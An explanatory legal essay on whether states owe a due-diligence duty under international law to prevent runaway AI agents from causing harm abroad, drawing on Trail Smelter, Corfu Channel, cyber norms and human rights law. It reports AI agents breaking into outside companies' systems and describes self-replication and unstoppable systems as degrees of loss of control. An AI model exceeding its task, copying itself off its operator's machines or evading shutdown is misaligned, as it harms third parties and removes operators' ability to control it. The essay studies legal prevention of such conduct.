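# State due diligence obligations to prevent runaway AI behavior

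## State responsibility, prevention and runaway AI

State responsibility is the branch of international law that determines when a state has committed a wrong against other states and what it then owes them. A state can commit such a wrong by breaching its duty of prevention, which requires it to take reasonable care to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm in other states. Transboundary harm is damage that an activity in one state (the state of origin) causes in another (the affected state). The classic cases concern factory fumes, shared rivers and mines at sea.

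AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on computers with little human supervision, are a newer source of such harm. In 2026, several developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. Here, runaway AI means an AI system that acts outside its operators' authority and that they cannot promptly stop. Whether a state is responsible for the damage such a system does abroad depends on general rules that courts and diplomats developed long before they considered AI.

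### Where the rules come from

International law has no legislature, and states make most of it themselves, through treaties and custom. Treaties bind only the states that join them. Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them in the belief that they are law. A practice without that belief creates no rule. States regularly exchange gifts at summits, for example, but they do so out of courtesy. Custom is especially important for AI because a state cannot avoid a customary rule by declining to sign a treaty. No widely ratified treaty sets out what states must do about AI systems that escape their operators' control, so a claim over runaway AI will usually have to rest on the customary duty of prevention.

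In theory, courts do not make the law, but their statements about it carry great weight. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' principal court, decides disputes between states, and its judgments bind only the states in the case. It also gives advisory opinions on legal questions from the UN General Assembly and other authorised bodies. The most important opinion for the duty of prevention came on 23 July 2025, after the General Assembly asked the Court in March 2023 what states must do to protect the climate and what follows if they fail. HSF Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world* describes the procedure.

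An advisory opinion does not decide a case, and no state has to comply with one as such. Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) gives the usual view that the opinion is not binding but is authoritative guidance on existing obligations. In *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, the law firm Hausfeld goes a little further and expects the opinion to help new custom form. Law firms have a commercial interest in litigation, but these two are orthodox on this point. The Court was describing rules that it found to be binding already, so a state that wants to disregard the opinion has to argue that the Court misread the law, which is possible but difficult. The Court was answering a question about greenhouse gases, so anyone who relies on the opinion for AI must also show that its reasoning carries over.

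The rules on responsibility itself are set out in the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, finished in 2001 with a long commentary. The articles are not a treaty, and the Commission described them as part codification and part "progressive development", meaning that some of them may have been ahead of the custom of the day. Courts and scholars still routinely rely on them, and Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* treats them as the authoritative codification of the subject. The Commission deliberately left out what states' duties are and covered only what happens when a state breaks one, so an adviser has to establish the duty of prevention from other sources.

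### Attribution and breach

Under article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Because a state can act only through people, rules of attribution decide whose acts count as acts of the state.

A state can be responsible for its omissions as much as for its actions. The Commission's main illustration is the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The ICJ held Albania responsible without finding that it had laid the mines, because it knew, or must have known, that they were there and warned nobody. Runaway AI raises a similar issue, since the state held responsible for the harm may not be the one that caused it.

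Under article 3, international law alone determines whether an act is an international wrong, so a state cannot plead that its own statutes permitted or even required the conduct. Nor can it plead that its parliament never passed an AI law or that its constitution leaves the matter to its provinces. Under article 4, legislatures, courts, ministries and local authorities are all organs of the state, and their acts and omissions count as the state's own.

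The Commission found that state responsibility does not generally require intent to harm or actual damage. Whether either is required depends on the particular duty. For example, a state that promises by treaty to enact a uniform law breaks its promise by not enacting it, and no other state has to show a loss. The duty to prevent harm includes a standard of care, due diligence, by which a state's efforts are judged.

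### Why a private laboratory is usually not the state

The companies that build the most capable AI systems are mostly private, and the conduct of private persons is not, as such, attributable to a state, whatever their nationality, residence or place of incorporation. The Commission reasoned that responsibility should depend on what the state does as an organisation, and that the law should recognise when people act on their own account.

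Weaker links to government usually do not make a laboratory's conduct attributable to the state. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the ICJ found that the United States had heavily funded and supported the contra rebels, but declined to attribute all their acts to it. Attribution would have required effective control of the particular operations. In the *Tadić* case, which also concerned an armed group, an international criminal tribunal later preferred a looser test of "overall control", though the International Law Commission pointed out that the tribunal was deciding a different kind of question. A state-owned company's conduct is also normally its own, unless the company exercises public powers or the state uses its control to bring about a specific result. A licence to operate is ordinary regulation and does not confer governmental authority. A laboratory with public grants, a licence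 and a few ministry contracts therefore remains, for most purposes, a private party.

International law also puts few duties directly on AI laboratories. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this point about human rights law, which places its obligations on states and imposes no legal duty on private developers to take precautions against AI as an existential threat. An affected state will therefore direct any international claim at the state of origin, and will have to base it on what that state itself failed to do.

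In 1923, gunmen on Greek soil killed the chairman and several members of a commission marking the border between Greece and Albania. The jurists whom the League of Nations consulted said that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue the criminals. Similarly, in the *Tehran* case of 1980, Iran was not responsible, as such, for the militants' initial seizure of the American embassy, but it was responsible for its authorities' failure to protect the embassy and to recover it. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson, 2023) distinguishes a state's responsibility for its own negligence from its responsibility for private conduct that is attributed to it.

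In the passages of its climate opinion collected in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, the Court accepted that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private actors under its jurisdiction. HSF Kramer infer that the wrong is the state's breach of its obligation, not the emission itself. If the same reasoning applied to AI agents, the wrong would be the state's failure to take reasonable care in overseeing the laboratory, and the agent's intrusion would be the resulting harm. Contributors to Just Security, an online forum on law and security, accept roughly this position and would extend it to malfunction as well as misuse. They write that international law "arguably" imposes the duty, which is a fair qualification because the step from emissions to agents still has to be argued.

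A claim based on omission can mostly avoid the scholarly dispute over how to assess responsibility for harm done by partly autonomous systems, because it concerns the conduct of officials who did or did not regulate, inspect or intervene. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) addresses the disputed question. Jaemin Lee considers it unsettled, and worries that if AI systems outgrow human control it would be hard to blame a creator or owner who neither knew of nor controlled what they did. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2024) replies that the existing rules of attribution are adequate. The system's autonomy still matters in an omission claim, because it affects what officials could have foreseen.

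### When the state runs the AI

When a state organ such as an army unit, an intelligence service or a tax office runs an AI agent, whatever the organ does in its official capacity is the state's conduct, even if the organ disobeys orders. In the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that status gave them. Boutin argues that a state's responsibility for military AI can begin before anyone uses it, during development or purchase, if the state does not make sure that the system can comply with the state's obligations.

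Private contractors sit in between. Under article 8, private conduct is attributable to a state if the person or group is in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control. Suppose a ministry hires a company to run an agent on a lawful task, and the agent wanders into a hospital network abroad. The Commission's commentary gives both sides something to use:

- A state that gives lawful instructions to people who are not its organs does not, in general, assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. Conduct only loosely connected with an operation, which has escaped the state's control, is not the state's.
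- If the state had effective control of the operation, its disregarded instructions are no defence.

This is awkward to apply to a machine because the Commission was writing about people and insisted that an act of the state must involve some human action or omission. The sensible reading is probably to look at the humans who launched and supervised the agent, and to ask whether the intrusion was incidental to their work for the ministry or went clearly beyond it. If attribution fails, the ministry can still be challenged for its own carelessness in commissioning the work. A state can also make private conduct its own by adopting it afterwards (article 11), as Iran did when its leaders endorsed the occupation of the embassy.

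### Three degrees of runaway AI

The term "runaway AI" covers situations that differ greatly in how much a state can still do about them. In the mildest, an agent exceeds its task by doing something its operators did not authorise, and they notice or stop it too late. Self-replication is more serious. An AI system copies itself, with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), to machines its operator does not control and runs there. In the most extreme case, nobody can stop the system, including its developer and governments.

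This ladder resembles one that Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) proposed at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales, severity of harm and difficulty of interruption, and sorted them into "deviation", "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. The two ladders match only loosely, because the paper's strict category means maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction, whereas a system nobody can stop might do only steady, moderate damage. Stix and colleagues also found no agreed definition of loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat it as irreversible, while the International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path back to control. An adviser should therefore be careful with the phrase. The duty of prevention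 depends on the risk of significant harm abroad, so an agent that merely exceeds its task can trigger the duty if the damage is bad enough.

As of October 2026, only the mildest degree of runaway behavior has a solid public record. Scarcella and Merken (2026), in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had breached outside companies, and The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who’s to blame?* notes that OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot" in its own post-mortem. These incidents began as tests, but they are still evidence about the outside world because the agents entered the systems of real companies that were not part of the tests. There is no comparable record of AI replicating itself onto outside machines or of a system that nobody can stop.

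The degree of runaway behaviour matters legally because it changes what a state can usefully do. While an agent is only exceeding its task, the state of origin can act through the operator, who can usually still access the machine. Once copies are running in other countries, the machines are on other governments' territory, and the state of origin may have little left to control. If nobody can stop the system, the state's responsibility depends almost entirely on what it did or failed to do earlier.

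### The order of the questions

Someone advising or judging a state has eight questions to answer. The order matters because an answer at one step can end the inquiry or change what the later steps require.

1. Does the duty of prevention apply to this AI activity and this kind of harm? If the state ran the system itself, ask also whether it breached some more direct obligation.
2. Which state owes the duty? The developer, the data centre and the operator may be in different countries, and more than one state can be responsible for the same damage.
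3. What did that state know, and what should it have known? The law calls the second part constructive knowledge. Albania lost on a version of it.
4. What care did it owe, given the risk and its means?
5. What did it actually do, in rules, inspections and orders, before the harm and while it was going on?
6. Whom did it tell, and when?
7. What can the affected state prove, both about the failure and about the link between that failure and its losses?
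8. What follows? The answer may include stopping the breach, compensation, or lawful countermeasures by the injured state.

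## Whether the duty of prevention covers AI systems

No international court has decided whether a state must take care that AI systems under its jurisdiction do not cause harm abroad. An argument for such a duty could draw on environmental law, where courts have developed the duty of prevention furthest, or on the ICJ's *Corfu Channel* judgment, under which a state may not knowingly let others use its territory against the rights of other states. It could also draw on human rights law, which obliges states to protect life. Because these bodies of law protect different things, an AI agent that shuts down a foreign power station may fall under different rules from one that copies a foreign ministry's files, and some harms may not be covered by any of them.

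### The smelter at Trail

The duty of prevention grew out of a dispute about a privately owned zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, sulphur dioxide from the smelter damaged forests, soil and crops in Washington State. Canada and the United States signed a convention in 1935, which the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) reproduces. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932. Three arbitrators were to decide whether the damage had continued, whether the smelter had to stop causing it, and what operating rules and compensation should follow.

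The Trail Smelter arbitrators ruled on past damage in 1938 and gave their final award in 1941. They held that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is of serious consequence and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. They ordered the smelter to refrain from causing further damage and held Canada responsible, although a private company owned the smelter. Canada's responsibility for a private company's smelter makes the award an attractive precedent for AI, since private companies also own most of the most capable systems.

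The *Trail Smelter* award is a narrower precedent than its fame suggests. Canada had accepted international responsibility in a convention before the hearings began, so the arbitrators did not have to decide whether a state would be liable without such acceptance. The two governments had also instructed them to apply American law alongside international law. Much of the award's authority comes from the courts and lawyers who relied on it later. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), in which Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorised on their shared river, the ICJ described prevention as a customary rule. A state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities in its territory, or in any area under its jurisdiction, that significantly damage another state's environment. Even *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law* (Kenny, 2023), which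 opposes extending such duties to computer networks, accepts this one for the environment. It objects only to the common name "no-harm rule", because the rule requires effort and does not forbid all harm.

The word "environment" makes it hard to apply the duty of prevention to AI, because harm to a hospital's computers, for example, is not environmental harm. The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion, though broad, also concerned the environment. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) argues that the rule was never purely environmental. It traces the rule to older disputes about weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, and quotes an International Law Commission rapporteur who denied in 1983 that anyone had meant to confine the subject to ecology. The Trail arbitrators referred to a state's duty to protect others against "injurious acts by individuals from within their jurisdiction"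 (quoted in Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021, *'Cyber Due Diligence'*). This history makes a wider rule plausible, but it is weaker evidence that states accept one today, and custom depends on what states accept.

### Harm through physical consequences

The International Law Commission adopted its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* in 2001, the year it finished its articles on state responsibility. Article 3 requires a state of origin to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm or, at any event, to minimise the risk of it. These articles are not a treaty either, but Coco and de Souza Dias regard article 3 as a statement of existing customary international law.

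Much of the text fits AI. The articles deal with activities that are lawful in themselves, as training and running a model generally is. They cover real detrimental effects on matters such as human health, industry, property or agriculture, as well as the environment. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. The Commission also included activities with a low probability of causing disaster, so an affected state would not have to show that a catastrophe was likely.

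The difficulty is that the articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. The Commission set this limit to keep the subject manageable and to exclude the damage that one country's monetary or economic policies can do to another. If an AI agent running in a data centre in one state opens the wrong valves at a waterworks in another, and people fall ill, the harm is physical. The activity is also physical in a sense, since the data centre occupies land and draws power. But the harm reaches the second state through code, rather than through the air as it did in the smelter case.

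A tribunal faced with sick or dead people would probably accept the physical link in the waterworks case, though it would be extending the articles a little. The Commission wanted the harm to flow from the physical quality of the activity itself. Its commentary uses the example of a weapons stockpile, where the articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion but not the chance that someone later uses the weapons in a war. A strict reader could therefore doubt that the waterworks case qualifies. But nobody chooses to do the damage when an AI system runs away, so it resembles the accidental explosion more than the war.

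The articles are not much help with stolen files or corrupted records. Coco and Dias accept that the Commission limited its text to physical uses of territory with physical effects, but they argue that customary law is broader. Their examples of non-physical harm are revenue lost through the drawing of a boundary, anxiety about potential nuclear damage, and the cost of relocating people. From these, they conclude that a state could be liable when someone on its territory uses AI to extract private data from another country. The examples are too weak to support that conclusion. The first rests on one judge's separate opinion in a case about the seabed, and nuclear anxiety is still fear of a physical event. A state whose only complaint is copied data would do better to rely on *Corfu Channel*.

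### The Corfu Channel rule

On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers entered the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. They followed a channel in Albanian waters that minesweepers had cleared in 1944 and checked in 1945. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the destroyer *Volage* struck another while towing her. According to the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the explosions killed 45 officers and sailors and wounded 42. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes and cut 22 moored mines.

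Britain alleged that Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. The Court found no proof of this and did not establish who laid them, but it inferred from circumstantial evidence that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge. Albania notified no one, did not warn the approaching ships, and later protested about the British fleet but never about the minelaying. The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five.

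IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016) reproduces the passage in which the Court derived Albania's duty to warn from several well-recognised principles, including considerations of humanity and the freedom of maritime communication. The principle that matters for AI is that no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

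In some ways *Corfu Channel* is a better model for runaway AI than *Trail Smelter*, because the Court held Albania responsible without a polluting industry or a finding about what the minelayers intended. Coco and Dias add that the harmful act can come from private persons and need not be an international wrong by another state. A state that learned a laboratory's agent was loose in foreign networks and kept quiet would be in a position close to Albania's.

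The rule, however, has two conditions that the duty of prevention lacks. A state must have actual or constructive knowledge of the particular acts, whereas a risk of significant harm can trigger the duty of prevention. The acts must also be contrary to a right of the affected state, such as the right of innocent passage that its ships had through the strait. An AI agent that causes physical damage on foreign soil infringes territorial sovereignty on almost any view, but states disagree about whether an agent violates sovereignty if it only enters a government network and reads what it finds there. The rule against intervention in another state's affairs does not fit well either, because it concerns coercion and a runaway agent is not carrying out any state's policy.

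Kenny would confine the Corfu Channel judgment further, arguing that Albania's duty came from the right of innocent passage and that later writers have turned one open-ended sentence into a universal rule. He is right that a claimant must identify a right. But the Court listed the freedom of maritime communication separately from the obligation concerning territory, which would be odd if the obligation concerned only shipping. The judgment is more naturally read as applying a general rule to a maritime case. Whether states accept that rule for computer networks is a separate question, on which they have said a good deal.

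### Binding rule or voluntary norm

Norm 13(c) in the 2015 report of a United Nations group of governmental experts on the security of information and communications technologies (ICTs) provides that states "should not knowingly allow their territory" to be a base for internationally wrongful acts using ICTs. The General Assembly endorsed the report by consensus. In 2021, a group of experts from 25 states, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, added that a state that becomes aware of such an act on its territory, or is notified of one in good faith, should take all appropriate and reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and address it. The groups adopted this as a voluntary, non-binding norm. Kenny points out that a parallel UN process open to all states could not agree even on non-binding wording in 2021.

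Read literally, norm 13(c) may not cover runaway AI, because it concerns internationally wrongful acts. Such acts normally have to be attributable to a state, and the acts of a private laboratory's AI agent usually are not. However, the experts also mentioned wrongful acts by non-state actors, so they may have been using the term "internationally wrongful acts" loosely. The wording of *Corfu Channel*, "acts contrary to the rights of other States", avoids the problem.

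The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial restatement by a group of experts, takes the opposite view of the law. Under its Rule 6, a state is legally bound to exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its government's control, to be used for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations. The experts declined to add a general duty to take preventive measures, which makes the manual much less useful for AI, because stopping an operation achieves little once copies of an AI system are running abroad.

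Governments have taken sides in published position papers:

- Coco and Dias report that Finland, France and the Netherlands refer to due diligence as an obligation as well as a principle. Germany regards it as applicable to cyberspace, in a position that CCDCOE's *Due diligence* quotes. (CCDCOE is a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn.) The Government of Ireland also considers that international law requires it.
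- Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada have framed it as a voluntary norm, according to CCDCOE. Coco and de Souza Dias count Argentina among the sceptics. The United States told the UN experts in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and legal belief that a general obligation would require.

The second group matters most for AI, because the companies whose models broke into outside systems in 2026 are American. If a government suffers such an intrusion and relies on *Corfu Channel*, the United States will probably answer that no such rule binds it in cyberspace. These papers all predate the intrusions, though, and governments may think differently about the rule after suffering one.

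States that accept the rule do not agree on its content. Ireland's position, available on the Cyber Policy Portal, includes a preventive element. A state cannot monitor everything on its territory, but it must take reasonable and feasible measures if it is aware of an identifiable risk. Ireland's example is a risk that people intend to conduct harmful operations, so its reasoning would have to be extended to cover a runaway agent whose operators intend no harm. The Dutch position, on the same portal, requires the affected state to suffer sufficiently serious adverse consequences, but these need not include physical damage. The duty could therefore cover an intrusion that only exposes or corrupts data.

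The 2021 experts wrote that norms and existing international law sit alongside each other, so adopting a voluntary norm does not repeal a binding rule that covers the same conduct. Calling the norm voluntary still makes it harder to argue that the binding rule exists, because states that believed themselves already bound had little reason to describe the same conduct as optional.

### The objection that there is no general duty

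A broader objection is that due diligence is not a duty in itself. McDonald (2019), then an assistant legal adviser at the British foreign ministry, argues that international law contains no general principle of due diligence. Particular rules may require diligence, and how much they require depends on the rule. Kenny finds the same approach in the ICJ's cases. When the Court held in 2007 that Serbia had failed to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, it said that the content of a duty to prevent varies from one instrument to another and that it was not trying to establish a general doctrine. On this view, one cannot take the diligence that states owe over rivers and apply it to software.

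Coco and de Souza Dias concede most of this. They too treat due diligence as a standard of conduct inside other rules, and they describe the law as a "patchwork" of such rules, including the *Corfu Channel* rule and the duty of prevention. The concession does little to weaken their position, because McDonald's argument defeats only a claim that a state "failed to exercise due diligence". A claimant can still argue that the state breached its duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, since that is a specific rule with diligence as its standard. Claimants should therefore always plead the rule, not just the standard.

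The remaining disagreement is about the starting point. Coco and de Souza Dias hold that international law applies to new technologies unless states make an exception. Kenny replies that states took years to develop duties of diligence for the environment and have not consented to them for cyberspace. He knows of no state that defends its networks because it believes the law of due diligence requires it to. He also stresses that an ordinary email may cross several countries, and that large volumes of malicious traffic pass through states that have no other connection with it.

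That last point is a good reason for caution about states that traffic merely passes through. It applies much less to a state where a known company trains and runs a powerful agent. Such companies are few, their data centres are large, and their government can inspect or license them much as it would a smelter. Kenny's argument from state practice still applies, because governments have barely begun to say what they owe one another over AI, but one of the main practical reasons for resisting a cyber rule does not carry over to AI.

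Two works apply the duty to AI directly, but Dias contributed to both, so they should not count as independent confirmation. Coco and Dias wrote their chapter in 2021, before AI agents were in wide use. One of their examples is a state that lets companies use facial recognition abroad on ethnic groups that the software was not trained to recognise. They argue that international obligations are technology-neutral, and they note that the parties to a UN weapons convention have agreed that international law governs autonomous weapons. That agreement shows that AI is not outside the law, but it concerned weapons and did not settle whether the duty of prevention covers a laboratory's AI agent.

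*Governing AI Agents Globally*, published in Just Security by the non-profit Partnership on AI, treats agents that act online as part of the ICT environment, so that the UN's voluntary norms apply to them too. It concedes that a state is usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and that an agent's actions may not be foreseeable. A state of origin will raise this defence, but it concerns the state's knowledge and does not remove the duty.

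### The right to life and catastrophic risk

Human rights law may cover the gravest risks from AI even without a rule about territory. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that it already obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of human extinction. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, but believing that such a catastrophe is possible is little evidence of how likely it is. Their argument depends on the risk being more than zero and the loss being irreversible.

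Druzin and his colleagues argue that the precautionary principle and the right to life together oblige governments to regulate AI development before anyone can say how probable a disaster is. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. They maintain that this has become a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment. They then apply it to the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They find that existing law does not meet this obligation. The EU's AI Act has provisions for switching systems off but does not address extinction, and neither does the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, which they describe as the first binding treaty on the risks of AI.

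Each step can be disputed. Druzin and his colleagues acknowledge that the legal contours of the precautionary principle remain unsettled. Calling it a "general principle" also invites an objection that Kenny raises against the Tallinn experts. Unlike custom, a general principle does not require proof of state practice and of states' belief that the practice is legally required, and critics in the International Law Commission and the General Assembly's legal committee worry that such principles will become a kind of "custom-lite". In right-to-life cases, the European Court of Human Rights has usually asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk, and a remote chance of extinction falls far short of that test.

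Someone killed abroad by a runaway system would also have an uncertain claim against the state of origin. The main global human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, protects individuals within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The committee that monitors the covenant reads it as also requiring states to consider people abroad whose lives their activities affect directly and foreseeably. The United States disputes that reading, and China has signed the covenant but never ratified it.

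The objection about borders is weaker for larger catastrophes, because a disaster that threatened everyone would also threaten the state of origin's own residents, whom it must protect on any reading of the law. This argument is therefore strongest for extinction, where the evidence of risk is most disputed, and rather weak for the intrusions that have actually occurred.

In the table, "firm" means a settled rule covers the harm with at most a small extension, "arguable" means the claim depends on a point that states or leading scholars dispute, and "weak" means the claim would probably need new law.

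| Harm abroad | Duty of prevention | *Corfu Channel* rule | Human rights law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage, injury or death | Fairly firm, if the tribunal accepts damage done through networks as a physical consequence | Fairly firm once the state knows or should know, though the United States and others would contest it for cyberspace | Arguable for victims abroad |
| Intrusion into government systems | Weak, unless physical damage follows | Arguable, and the best basis available; depends on whether the intrusion violates sovereignty | Weak for the government; arguable for people whose private records the agent exposes |
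| Economic loss | Firm only where the loss follows from physical damage; otherwise weak | Arguable if the state can identify a right of its own and serious consequences; weak for ordinary business losses | Weak |
| Global catastrophe | Fairly firm, since a low probability of disaster is enough | Arguable once a dangerous system is known to be loose; weak for a remote risk | Arguable, mainly as a duty to the state's own residents |

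## An obligation of conduct and when it is breached

The duty of prevention is an obligation of conduct, so a state that makes adequate efforts meets it even if harm still occurs. A state breaches an obligation of result, by contrast, if it fails to bring about or avoid a stated outcome, however hard it tried.

A treaty clause requiring states to "supervise laboratories adequately" would create an obligation of conduct. To decide whether a state had complied, a tribunal would look at its laws, inspections and orders. If an AI agent got past competent inspectors and damaged a foreign hospital, the state would still have met this obligation. A clause providing that "no self-replicating system shall leave this territory" would most naturally create an obligation of result. The state would breach it if even one copy reached a foreign server, however good its inspectors were.

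### Adequate means and best efforts

The most useful precedent for a state that supervises risky private companies comes from deep-sea mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company needs a state sponsor to mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and the sponsor has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) advised on what that phrase requires in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

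The Chamber thought it unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by people under its jurisdiction, but equally unsatisfactory to excuse the state because private conduct is not its own. It therefore held that a sponsor must use adequate means and make its best possible efforts, but need not secure compliance in every case. Drawing on the ICJ's *Pulp Mills* judgment, it added that a state must enforce its rules with some vigilance and monitor the companies concerned. On this reasoning, a state that had a strict law on containing AI agents but nobody to inspect the laboratories would not meet this standard.

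The standard of diligence also changes. According to the Chamber, new scientific or technological knowledge can make existing measures inadequate, and riskier activities call for more care. A government might therefore have a weak defence if it still relies on rules from before AI agents could break into outside systems.

The analogy with mining is limited because a sponsoring state agrees by treaty to answer for its supervision of a particular company, whereas a state that merely hosts an AI laboratory has made no such promise. But the Chamber supported its reading with *Pulp Mills* and the International Law Commission's work on transboundary harm, so its account of diligence is not limited to the seabed.

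The ICJ had applied a similar standard four years earlier, when it held that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide at Srebrenica. It did not attribute the massacres to Serbia or find Serbia complicit. The evidence did not conclusively show that anyone had told Belgrade at the time of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica. However, Serbia had closer political, military and financial links with the perpetrators than any other party to the Genocide Convention, and could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk of genocide.

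The International Court of Justice (2007) held that a state must employ "all means reasonably available" to prevent genocide but does not have to succeed. A state is responsible if it "manifestly failed" to take measures within its power that might have contributed to preventing genocide. How much it must do depends largely on its capacity to influence the people concerned, which varies with distance, its ties to them and what international law allows it to do. On that test, a government must do far more about an AI laboratory at home than about copies of an AI system already running abroad.

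The Court also held that a state cannot escape a finding of breach by proving that its own best efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. (Whether the state must pay compensation is a separate question of causation.) A state accused of failing to prevent runaway AI behavior would probably try the same excuse. The Court confined its ruling to the Genocide Convention, so a claimant in an AI case would have to show that the customary duty works the same way. It probably does on this point, since a duty to make efforts would mean little if a state could excuse its inaction by calling the effort hopeless.

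### When the breach occurs

Under article 14(3) of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state breaches an obligation "to prevent a given event" when the event occurs, and the breach lasts for as long as the event continues. A government that neglects its AI laboratories for years would therefore not breach such an obligation if nothing goes wrong, although the neglect alone would seem to breach a duty of effort.

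In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ relied on article 14(3) to hold that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. The duty to act begins earlier, when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. Suppose a regulator receives a report in January that a laboratory's agents can get past their limits, and ignores it. In June an agent shuts down part of a foreign power grid, which recovers in August. The regulator should have acted from January, but on the Court's approach the breach runs from June to August.

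This timing could matter for a treaty with a withdrawal clause. Under article 13 of the Commission's articles, a state breaches an obligation only if it is bound by that obligation at the time. A state could supervise its laboratories badly, leave the treaty, and then have an AI escape because of that neglect. On a strict reading of article 14(3), the state would not have breached the treaty, although it would still have its customary duty. Drafters could close this gap by extending the treaty to escapes that result from conduct before withdrawal.

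The rule goes back to Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who designed the International Law Commission's project. Under his draft article 23, a state breached a duty to prevent an event only if the event occurred and the state's lack of prevention had made it possible. In the Commission's *Summary record of the 1476th meeting* (1978), he supported this with evidence that states did not sue or protest until something harmful had happened. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a state that has suffered no harm rarely has much reason to sue, whatever the law is.

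Paul Reuter, another member of the Commission, was not persuaded. He asked whether a state that failed to protect an ambassador would avoid responsibility if the ambassador escaped an assassination attempt by his own efforts, and whether the world must wait for a pollution disaster before it can say that a state failed to take precautions. He suggested that the answer should depend on the risk. If a state could define the risk precisely in advance, failing to take proportionate measures should itself be a breach. Otherwise, it would become clear what the state should have prevented only after the damage occurred.

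Ago answered the ambassador example well. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1477th meeting* (1978), he distinguished the event from the damage. He said the state's duty was to prevent the attack, so it was responsible even if the ambassador was unhurt. The pollution example is harder, and Ago replied only that states may also have separate duties to adopt particular measures, such as rules on pollution.

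The distinction between event and damage matters for AI because different rules concern different events. Under the duty of prevention, the event is significant harm in another state. An idle copy of an AI system on a foreign machine would probably not qualify. Under a treaty against self-replication, the event could be the copying itself.

Ago called prevention an obligation of result, a term that can mislead a modern reader. He meant that a state could choose its own means, not that it guaranteed success, and he told the Commission that such duties were not normally absolute, though some might be. In a later draft, the International Law Commission deleted his article 23 and its separate articles on conduct and result, but kept the rule on timing. Article 23 of the final text is about force majeure, an event that makes it impossible for a state to perform its obligation, so the meaning of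 a citation to "article 23" depends on its date.

A claimant could still argue that article 14(3) does not fit the customary duty. Article 3 of the Commission's articles on transboundary harm also covers minimising the risk of harm, which a state can fail to do even if no harm occurs. The general commentary to *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* also places prevention in the phase before harm might occur. The argument has some merit, but a tribunal would probably follow the ICJ, which described article 14(3) as a general rule of state responsibility.

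A finding of breach would come too late to help after an AI disaster that nobody could reverse. But a court can sometimes intervene before the harm occurs. In April 1993, more than two years before the Srebrenica massacre, the ICJ ordered Yugoslavia to ensure that armed groups subject to its influence did not commit genocide. It could do so because Bosnia had already brought a case. The massacre still happened, so such an order does not guarantee prevention.

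### Duties that a state can breach without harm

Some duties require a specific step, and a state breaches them by not taking it. Ago's example was the duty not to tolerate terrorist organisations that target another state, which a state breaches even if no attack follows. When a colleague raised *Corfu Channel*, Ago distinguished two duties that the case could involve. A state breaches a duty to warn others of a danger as soon as it fails to warn them, but it breaches a duty to prevent an accident only if the accident happens.

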